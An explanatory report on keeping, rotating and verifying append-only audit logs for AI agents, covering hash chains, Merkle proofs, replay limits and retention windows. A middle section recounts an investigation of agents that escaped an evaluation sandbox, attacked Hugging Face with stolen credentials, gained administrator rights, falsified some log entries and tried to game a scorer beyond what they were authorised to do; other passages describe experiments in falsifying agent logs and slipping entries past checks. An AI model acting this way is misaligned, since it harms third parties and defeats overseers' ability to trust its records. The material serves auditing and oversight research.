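# Retention and Rotation of Append-Only Audit Logs for AI Systems

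## What is an append-only audit log, and why would anyone delete from one?

An audit log is a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, actions and outcomes, which an organisation keeps so that others can check them later. In an append-only log, new entries go at the end, and nobody may change, reorder or remove earlier ones. Companies that run AI agents (programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through software tools) can use such logs to show what the agents did. The logs grow as the agents run and accumulate personal data, so operators usually delete older entries after a fixed period.

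Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan in January, and the applicant complains in October because she believes the agent looked up somebody else's debts. To answer her, the bank has to find out which application the agent read, what the credit bureau sent back, which version of the model processed both, and whether any employee approved the refusal. It also has to convince her, or a court, that nobody has altered the record since January. If the bank deletes log entries after six months, the agent's log no longer helps with either task.

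### What an entry holds

Log entries come from a loop that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes. The software around the model receives a request, combines it with stored memory and descriptions of the available tools, and passes the result to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the answer to a list of messages, which the model reads on its next turn. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps. A single refusal may therefore produce a long list of messages, and the applicant sees only the last one.

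An audit log turns steps of this loop into entries. For the loan, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Content in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Input | The application form, or a hash of it |
| Model version | The model's identifier and the version of the agent software |
| Tool call | A query to the credit bureau, with the customer number as its argument |
| Result | The bureau's answer, or an error |
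| Approval | The permission that covered the action, and who gave it |
| Time | Date and time of the action |

Real formats differ in detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives sample entries for an agent that sends email. These also carry a correlation identifier, a label that lets a checker match the entry to another system's record of the same email. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a field that states whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. That matters for approvals, because an entry written afterward cannot show that the agent had to pass a check before acting. Sharif's format also bars raw inputs and outputs and stores only their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. The bank could use it to confirm that a saved copy of the application is the one the agent read, but could not recover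 the application from it. The proposal has no official standing so far, since Sharif posted it as an individual draft at the IETF, which publishes internet standards, and anyone may post such a draft.

### Append-only, tamper-evident and write-once

People often treat these words as synonyms, although a different person can defeat each kind of protection.

Append-only is a rule about how a program accepts data. The bank's logging program has a function for adding an entry but none for changing one. This restricts everyone who has to go through the program, most importantly the agent, but not an administrator who can open the underlying files. Zhang (2026) built an append-only log of agent actions and acknowledges in *Right to History* that a user with full control of the machine can stop the logging program, alter the stored data and recompute the log's hashes to match.

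A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect changes, though it can't prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's operator is dishonest. They considered it impractical to stop the operator from destroying or altering records in its own custody, so they aimed to make sure that it gets caught. Their design needs at least one incorruptible auditor, and an operator who knows that nobody will examine a particular part of the log can falsify that part freely. An operator without outside auditors can therefore defeat tamper evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that when an organisation runs a log within its own trust domain, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

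With write-once storage, the device or storage service blocks any change or deletion before a set date. In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach briefly dismiss such appliances because their security "depends on correct operation". Whoever controls the device can defeat the protection, and where software enforces the rule on ordinary disks, an insider with physical access to them may be able to bypass it. Write-once storage also preserves false entries along with true ones.

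### A hash chain of four entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Let the loan leave four entries:

- e₁: the agent receives the application
- e₂: the agent queries the credit bureau under a customer number and gets an answer
- e₃: the model decides to refuse
- e₄: the agent sends the refusal letter

With H for the hash function, ‖ for joining two pieces of data and h₀ for a fixed starting value, the rule is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ). Written out:

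- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

Suppose the agent did use the wrong customer number, and in February an employee corrects the number in e₂ to hide the mistake. A checker who recomputes the chain from h₀ gets the stored value for h₁ but different values for the other three hashes. The new h₂ differs because it is computed from e₂, and the new h₃ and h₄ differ because each is computed from the hash before it.

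A checker can also test each link separately, using the stored hash of the previous entry. If entry 2 was edited, only the second link fails, because the stored h₂ and the untouched e₃ still give h₃. This shows the checker where the edit happened. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, reports the first break it finds and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or an altered row. In the format that Sharif proposes, each entry stores its predecessor's hash but not its own, so an edit to entry 2 shows up at entry 3, and the chain does not yet cover the newest entry.

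The employee can recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ and overwrite the old values, which makes the forged chain consistent from end to end. Deleting e₄ and h₄ also works, because the three remaining entries still form a valid chain. Signatures do not help if the forger holds the signing key. A copy of the old h₄ held by someone else would expose either change. The operator can give an outside party a checkpoint every hour or every day. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's length and last hash at a given time. *aiAuthZ* has a function that returns the latest hash for this purpose. Zhao describes a constructed case in which an agent's log is chained, signed and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four emails and the log only three. Without an outside checkpoint, the auditor cannot rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain.

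### Merkle trees and their two kinds of proof

These techniques are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and forward to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Later designs moved away from plain hash chains because chains are slow to check. Crosby and Wallach report that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take an 800 MB trace with a classic hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

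The saving comes from a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, covers every entry. For the four loan entries it looks like this:

```
            root
          /      \
         p        q
        / \      / \
       a   b    c   d
       |   |    |   |
       e₁  e₂   e₃  e₄
```

At the bottom, a, b, c and d are the hashes of the individual entries. One level up, p is the hash of a and b joined together, q is the hash of c and d, and the root above them is the hash of p and q. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one prefix byte before an entry and a different one before a pair of hashes, which keeps anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the employee edits e₂, then b, p and the root change, and the other four hashes stay the same. A checkpoint for a tree contains the number of entries and the root.

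An inclusion proof is the short list of hashes needed to show that an entry is in the log with a given root. For e₂ these are a and q. The applicant's lawyer hashes e₂ to get b, joins b to a and hashes the pair to get p, then joins p to q and hashes again. If the result matches the root in a checkpoint from January, e₂ was in the log in January in this exact form. The lawyer doesn't need to see any other customer's entry. The proofs stay short as the log grows. At 10,000 entries, Zhang reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes, enough for fourteen 32-byte hashes.

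A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that the operator has added new entries without changing old ones. Suppose the log has grown from four entries to seven. The three new entries form a subtree with a top hash s, and the new root is the hash of the old root and s. Someone who kept the old root needs only s. She hashes the old root and s together and compares the result with the new root. If e₂ had changed, the two would not match. Other sizes can require more hashes. From three entries to seven, the proof has four (c, d, p and s), because e₄ has since joined e₃ under q and the checker must rebuild both roots from smaller parts. The number of hashes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one, which is 28 for 80 million entries.

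Neither kind of proof stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to the applicant and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing fails against such an operator. The usual remedy is a witness, an independent party that keeps or countersigns checkpoints. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a design in which the witness compares each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted for the same log. If the two are inconsistent, the witness must refuse to countersign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. A witness that the operator runs does not count. Entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than those in an unwitnessed log, so if the bank sends checkpoints once a day, its employee has roughly a day to alter an entry undetected.

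The mathematics behind a tamper-evident log cannot show whether an entry is true, or whether the software left one out. If the records are false, the most it can provide is what Mih calls "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. How much this matters depends on who writes the log. Zhao cites a recent preprint describing a test in which 28 omissions and fabrications were planted in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. This was one small test, but the result is expected, because a hash chain protects whatever the software records, whether or not it is accurate or complete.

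### Rotation, retention and pruning

Rotation means closing the current log file or segment and starting a new one. It deletes no data, although people often use "log rotation" loosely for everything that happens to old logs. The retention window is how long the operator keeps entries, and an entry expires when it is older than that window. Expiry doesn't remove the entry by itself, so a person or program still has to act on it. One way to do so is pruning, in which the operator deletes the oldest entries but keeps some hashes that stand for them.

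Rotation and retention are separate decisions. One bank might rotate its log every midnight and keep every segment forever. Another might write to a single log for ten years without rotating it, and each night delete entries older than six months. Expired entries can also survive, for instance under a legal hold, an order or decision that suspends deletion of records relevant to a case. If the applicant had complained in March, the bank could have placed a hold on the January entries, but by October they would already have been deleted under a six-month limit.

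Sharif's draft keeps the steps separate. Each agent session ends with a closing entry, the retention period starts from that entry, and deletion has its own procedure. The draft recommends a retention period of twelve months for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, double the legal minimum, and six months for others. The loan entries would still exist in October under the twelve-month period, but would have expired in July under the six-month one. Because the period starts only when a session closes, an agent whose session stays open for weeks produces entries that are kept for weeks longer than the nominal period.

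Rotation requires choosing whether a new segment starts from the last hash of the old one, which affects whether later deletions can be detected. In Sharif's draft, every session begins a new chain with an empty predecessor field. Deleting an entire session therefore breaks no links in the others, and can be detected only if a record of the session exists elsewhere. The draft recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate append-only system.

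### Why operators delete

An operator might delete entries to save money, because an agent's log keeps growing and the operator pays to store, back up and search it. Privacy is a stronger reason in the loan case. The entries contain the income, address and debts of every applicant, including the great majority who will never complain, and European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances.

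Legal exposure is another reason to delete logs. *Vanish*, a 2009 design by Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues for data that destroys itself, lists legal actions alongside carelessness and theft as ways private data gets out. A bank's lawyers may well prefer that old transcripts no longer exist when an opponent asks for them. But deleting a transcript could also hurt the bank, because it might have shown that the refusal was sound. The bank doesn't always have a choice, since many countries require businesses to retain certain records. Crosby and Wallach put the number of US regulations on data storage and management at more than 10,000.

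The last reason to delete entries is security, because an entry that no longer exists cannot leak. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's internal messages may contain sensitive data that nobody meant to show the user. The agents they studied also need passwords and access keys to do their work, and if any of these end up in the log, a thief who copies the log gets them too. This is a realistic risk, as OpenClaw, one of the most popular open-source agents, had more than 100 published vulnerabilities in roughly its first half year.

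The bank wants verifiability, meaning that an outsider can check that nobody has altered the log. It wants limited storage, so that the log and the personal data in it don't grow without end. And it wants reconstruction, which is working out from records what the agent saw, did and caused. These aims conflict as soon as the applicant's letter arrives. If the bank has kept every transcript, it can answer her in October or in ten years, but it also holds the financial details of everyone it ever refused. If it has kept only the hashes, it needs almost no storage to show that the sequence of entries is unchanged, but it cannot tell her whose debts the agent read. If it has deleted the January entries, hashes included, it cannot answer her at all, and a checker who starts from h₀ can no longer recompute the chain for the remaining entries.

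## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an AI system did?

Reconstruction has four levels, and a log may be enough for one and useless for another. If the applicant asks in her letter whose debts the agent looked up, the bank can answer from a good list of the agent's actions. But the bank can't use that list to determine whether the agent would refuse her again, because that depends on the model.

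| Level | Question in the loan case | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Whose debts did the agent look up, and did the letter go out? | Tool calls with arguments, results, times and approvals, and the other side's records, such as the credit bureau's list of queries |
| What the model saw | Which text did the model have as input when it decided to refuse? | The full input of every model call: instructions, memory, tool descriptions, tool results |
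| Whether the same output can be produced again | Does the model refuse if the bank runs the same application again? | The same inputs, the model itself, its settings, and details of the software and hardware that ran it |
| Why it acted | Did the debts cause the refusal? | The model's reasoning text, and some way of testing it |

### Actions and inputs

An investigator needs to know an action's arguments as well as its name. An entry that records a query to the credit bureau without the customer number is not enough to answer the applicant's question. Zhao points out this gap in an IETF working group's draft on agent identity, which lists the requested action among its minimum audit fields but not details such as an email's recipient. Zhao also warns against treating a configuration as a record of behaviour. The bank's settings may require human approval for every refusal, but only an entry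 from the run itself can show that somebody approved this refusal.

What the model saw can differ from what its tools returned, because the software around the model controls what reaches it. That software may shorten a long answer from the credit bureau, or drop older messages when the input gets too long. The model's input can even contradict the original result. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *Hearsay*, a study of the logs that agent software keeps about itself. In 11 runs of a coding agent, a small program they had inserted changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. An investigator who knew only that the test failed would conclude that the agent lied when it reported success, but the model's input would show that the agent passed on the result it had received.

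The bank therefore has to keep the complete input of every model call, in the order and form the model received it. Sharif's format is not enough because it records only hashes.

### Why replay often fails

Replay means running the same model again on the recorded inputs. It often fails, even with a full log, so the bank can't rely on storing only the inputs and regenerating the outputs when somebody asks for them.

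Language models usually pick each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. An operator can switch this off by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt can give different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

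Repeating a request to a model can give a different result because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends on the size of the batch of requests processed together, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a popular explanation, that the many parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete, since repeating one matrix multiplication on such a processor gives exactly the same bits every time. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the argument, the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still vary for the user, whose request lands in a different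 batch each time. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed only governs the sampling.

The differences start in the last digit of a token's score. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because a tiny change then alters which one the model picks, and the model continues from there. According to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the Thinking Machines researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter model and got 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

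Factors other than batching can also change outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that even when the server ran requests one at a time, outputs could change if it reused stored intermediate results from an earlier request with the same beginning, a common way to save computation. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software serving the model changed.

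Inexact reruns can still be useful to an auditor. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across several processors and models, and found the variation negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. So a rerun should usually reproduce a refusal that the model was nearly certain to give, but is less reliable for borderline applications. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds diverged at only a small number of token positions. An auditor with access to the model could therefore feed in the recorded output and check, token by token, whether the model would have chosen that token or one nearly tied with it. This would test whether the record is plausible without requiring an identical rerun.

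Exact replay is possible if the server always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch, but this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports average slowdowns of 34.35% for its own version and 61.5% for the one from Thinking Machines. *Same Request, Different Answer* adds that the SGLang benchmarks ran with the reuse of stored results switched off, so they do not measure its effect on the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when a single request in a batch needs determinism, the whole batch has to take the slower path, and throughput falls by 56%. The bank would also have to switch on deterministic mode before January. If the server processed the loan application in the ordinary way, a deterministic rerun in October will give stable results, but they need not match what the applicant received.

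All this assumes that the model still exists. Providers retire old versions, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that they may also replace a model without announcing it or changing its name. OpenAI's service returns a fingerprint of the system with each answer to help customers notice such changes. The log should record this fingerprint, since the model's name alone may not identify it.

An agent's tools may also return different results during a replay. The credit bureau's report in October will include debts that the applicant has taken on since January, and a web page the agent read may have changed or disappeared. A replay therefore has to give the model the recorded tool results, which works only as long as the model makes the same calls as before. If one different token leads it to query another database, there is no recorded result, and the replay has to stop or continue with invented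 data.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, an outside team tried to reconstruct a large incident from the month before, with far richer records than most auditors can expect. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside an internal software repository, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) pieced together what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over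 three visits. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

The team had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These records covered what happened and much of what the models saw, but not the time of each action. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not recover the rest within the available time and computing budget.

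The investigators had to estimate when actions happened, which would have been unnecessary if every entry had a time field. They searched for moments when an agent had learned the real time from its surroundings, for example by running a command that prints the date. For actions between two such moments, they assumed every step took the same amount of time. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and estimates are weakest where there are few of them.

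Most transcripts also had small gaps. Some broke off early, and others lost a stretch when the container (the closed-off computing environment in which an agent runs) reverted to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of that stretch. One agent later found messages it had written and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

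The investigators used the message board to estimate how much activity their transcripts were missing. They drew a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. For each message, an AI system searched all the transcripts for the action that had written it. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script behind it, but not the action itself, in several cases because the transcript had a gap or ended too early. It found no author for the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Because the sample was small, the usual formula gives a range of about 86% to 97% for the true share of messages whose exact action could be found. A separate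 estimate, that resets had destroyed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, agrees reasonably well.

The same method had revealed a much larger gap earlier. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an author in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%. No one could have known from the 285 transcripts alone that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

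The tracing provides little information about actions that left no message on this board. Agents also communicated through other channels, though Wijk and colleagues believe these carried a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators think nobody altered the messages in a way that matters, but cannot rule it out. A checkpoint from 13 July, held by an outside party, could have settled the question.

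About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant the investigators could not query the model or replay the agents' runs. Even with the model, the agents' tool calls would have run against changed systems, because OpenAI had also removed the software repository from the research environment and Hugging Face had replaced at least some of the stolen credentials.

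Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of API credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any.

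Reconciliation is the matching of an AI system's record against other records and real-world effects. OpenAI's own report shows how records from different organisations can confirm one another. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, so the detection delay was short and much of the evidence still existed. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, in which it had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account.

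### Why an intact log may be incomplete

The investigators could measure the gaps in the transcripts because the repository had stored the messages separately. Without that second record, a missing transcript would have left no trace. Zhao develops this into a general argument that includes a short proof.

Zhao considers a claim auditable if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. An example is the claim that in January the bank's agent queried the credit bureau only about people who had applied for a loan. One proven violation contradicts this claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every query and that every query complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. If a log has been lost,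 for example, the lack of a recorded approval doesn't prove that nobody gave one.

Two different histories could leave the same entries in the bank's log. In one, the agent makes two queries, both about applicants. In the other, it makes the same two and a third about a stranger, which its software never logs. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases on the claim that the agent queried only applicants. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because they establish the log's integrity (the entries are unaltered) but not its completeness (none are missing).

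The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and outside the audited party's control, and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

Zhao cites a test from an earlier version of *Hearsay* in which a hash chain missed all 28 planted falsehoods and an outside log caught them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made aider falsify the log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The researchers call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. Zhao's proof doesn't cover the invented sentences, because it assumes that nobody fabricates an action.

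Software can lose log entries even when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, and its log was missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The program accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, the program rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. The remaining log looks complete. If the bank's software worked like this, a rejected attempt to query a stranger's debts would leave no entry. SWE-agent was an outlier, though. Of 365 unaltered logs from several tools, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

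Careful reading does not make up for missing records. When Dai and colleagues changed logs in one place each, the best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human annotators, judging by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the unaltered ones.

### Where the log should sit

These results suggest moving at least one log outside the agent's software. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. There are several places to put one, and each has its own blind spots:

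| Place of the log | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software | The software's own account of the run, including internal steps | Anything the software drops or falsifies |
| Between the software and the model | The exact inputs and outputs of the model | Results that never go to the model, and false inputs that the software passes off as true |
| At the operating system | Programs started, how they ended, files changed | The text of a program's output |
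| At the model provider | The provider's copy of each model call | Anything that doesn't pass through the model |
| At the receiving end of an action, such as the credit bureau | The effects that arrived there | Actions that went elsewhere |

Dai and colleagues logged both the traffic with the model and the activity of the operating system. In the runs with the doctored test result, the traffic log contained the same false line as the agent's own log. The operating system log recorded that the test program ended with a failure, which exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs. The traffic log alone would have given a wrong account of what happened, although it correctly recorded what the model saw.

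The comparison has to run in both directions, because entries found only in the outside log point to omissions, while entries found only in the agent's log point to inventions. For a fairer test, the researchers fixed their matching rules in advance and then ran agents on a third company's model. The rules caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no alarm on 84 untouched logs. In an earlier round, the rules flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, mostly because those exceptions did not cover one harmless pattern in every format. A bank that adopted this approach should expect a similar period of adjustment.

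The approach can also fail against an opponent who knows the rules. When the researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to get invented entries past them, all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded, while none of the 65 attempts that used newly written text did. A one-line change to the rules fixed this in the next round. The study covered only 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each and a single operator.

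A more serious worry is that an agent may be able to tamper with the outside log. In the experiment with the third company's model, a logging program was the only way out of the isolated environment, and no agent got around it. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to work in isolation, but they ended up with administrator rights over the repository that held their messages. Placing a log outside the agent's software therefore protects it only if neither the agent nor its software can gain write access. This is a reason to send entries to a separate system that only accepts additions, with credentials that are never stored in the agent's environment.

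The operator can also rewrite an outside log if it runs that log itself. Dai and colleagues checked their log against the model provider's copies, and all 708 calls matched byte for byte. A bank that rents its model might get the same kind of confirmation if the provider keeps the calls long enough and agrees to release them. For the applicant's complaint, the credit bureau's list of queries may be even better, because it contains the customer number and the bank can't edit it. If no other party keeps such records, a witness can at least hold checkpoints of the outside log.

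The inner log is still necessary because it records steps that no outsider observes, and the comparison needs both records. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a gateway that the agent does not control and having the gateway write the second record. To limit the copying of personal data, that record should contain only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the loan, these might be the customer number, the time and a label that links the query to the agent's own entry, but not the applicant's debts.

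### Does recorded reasoning explain an action?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a log can store it. Researchers disagree about whether this text shows why the agent acted.

The Hugging Face case gives good reasons to keep agents' reasoning and messages. The record of actions shows agents breaking into servers that held evaluation data, which looks like an attempt to steal answers. But Wijk and colleagues concluded from the reasoning and messages that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. One agent also wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A list of network connections could not have shown that the agent understood it was exceeding its task. OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had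 doctored their reasoning. OpenAI reviewed such text from past training and evaluation runs to trace how the behaviour had developed. It also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it is judging its own product after the event.

However, the reasoning is the agent's own account of itself. An outside log can prove that the model produced a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. Readers find this hard to keep in mind. When Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to mark which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, the models overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described the use of stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent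 label without making clear that this was deceptive.

How candid a model's written reasoning is may also depend on whether the model expects it to be read. One of OpenAI's agents supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, a model trained differently might write more guardedly, and the same kind of record would be less useful.

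It is reasonable to keep the reasoning text and treat it as a hypothesis. Suppose the agent wrote that it refused a loan because of high debts. The bank can remove the debts from the recorded input, run the model a hundred times, and compare the number of refusals with the number from a hundred runs on the original application. If the number hardly changes, the debts were probably not the reason. Randomness that prevents exact replay does little harm to this test, because the outputs don't have to be identical. The test requires the model that made the decision, which is a practical reason to keep old versions available. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the model behind most of the agents, so their account of its motives relies on what those agents wrote and did.

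## How does a retention window limit the checking of past AI decisions?

The applicant in the loan case complained roughly nine months after the refusal, but the bank had deleted its entries after six. Whether anyone can still check an old decision depends largely on the retention window W and the detection delay D, which is the time between the event and the start of an investigation. Reconciliation requires D ≤ W, so the share of cases that an operator can still reconcile is the probability P(D ≤ W).

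### What a longer window adds

Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's own staff and monitors find problems after 60 days on average, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones. The probability that a problem is found within a retention window of W days is then 1 − e^(−W/60). Thirty days of logs cover 39% of cases and 180 days cover 95%, so six months, the EU's minimum for high-risk systems, looks generous.

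Now suppose a fifth of all cases come from customers' complaints, with a mean delay of 400 days. A refused applicant may not suspect a mix-up until another lender turns her down too. The share becomes 0.8 × (1 − e^(−W/60)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−W/400)):

| Window | Cases the bank finds itself | Complaints | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 7% | 33% |
| 180 days | 95% | 36% | 83% |
| 365 days | over 99% | 60% | 92% |
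| 730 days | over 99% | 84% | 97% |

With a 180-day window, the bank can reconcile 83% of all cases, but complaints make up about three quarters of the cases it can't. To cover 95% of all cases, it would need to keep logs for about 555 days, three times the window that was enough without complaints. Outsiders are therefore the most likely to find that the log entries they need have been deleted, and they also have the most reason to distrust the bank's word.

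The bank could easily choose too short a window if it based the choice on past investigations. In this example, the mean delay is 400 days for all complaints, but only 83 days for those that arrive while the logs still exist under a 180-day window. If staff close the late complaints as unanswerable and leave them out of the statistics, six months will seem like plenty. The bank should record the date of the disputed decision for every complaint, including those it can't answer.

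The formula optimistically assumes that somebody eventually notices every event, but no window covers an event that nobody notices. It also assumes that the entries are safe once an inquiry begins, but someone first has to find the log and stop its deletion. If that takes s days, the condition becomes D + s ≤ W. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes such delays in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, an interview about employees who use AI tools without approval. On numerous occasions her team asked an organisation for its logs and heard three days later that it couldn't find them or had never stored them. She says firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. Wityak gives no figures, and her company sells incident response. Still, a three-day search matters much more with a seven-day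 window than with a 180-day one.

The formula also assumes that the software wrote the entry. OpenAI (2026) described a failure of this kind on its status page. In November 2025 it split one service into several, and one of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish audit logs. These logs show business customers, for example, who created an access key or added a user. The service dropped the entries, and an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers on 19 February 2026 and fixed the cause within about two and a half hours.

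OpenAI could only partly restore the missing entries. No other system had recorded who performed each action, so those details are lost. A longer retention window for the audit log would not have saved anything. For several kinds of change, OpenAI could rebuild only the latest update to each item, because neither its cloud provider nor its own systems had a full history of database changes. In those cases, a longer window on a second source might have helped. OpenAI has since begun storing the actor's name in the database as well.

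### When several parties hold the records

A single decision often leaves records with several companies. Suppose the bank keeps its log for 180 days, the vendor of the credit-lookup tool keeps its log for 90, and the model provider keeps its copy of each call for 30. The bank can match all three records only if it asks within 30 days. With the delays from the example, it could do so in 33% of cases. In another 33% it would still have its own log and the vendor's, in 17% only its own, and in the remaining 17% no records. If the bank extended its window to ten years, it could still match all three in only 33% of cases.

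The bank can save the full text of each model call itself, which reconstruction requires anyway. It then still has the content after the provider's 30 days, but no longer has the provider's copy as independent confirmation. Dai and colleagues could check their log against the provider's copies only because those copies still existed. Once the provider's copies expire, an applicant who distrusts the bank has only the bank's version of the model's inputs and outputs, unless an outside party holds checkpoints of the bank's record.

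Model providers' windows are often the shortest in the chain. In 2025 the published terms for business customers of four large providers were roughly as follows:

| Provider | Default retention of API inputs and outputs, 2025 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for approved customers |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement; up to two years for content flagged as a breach of its usage policy |
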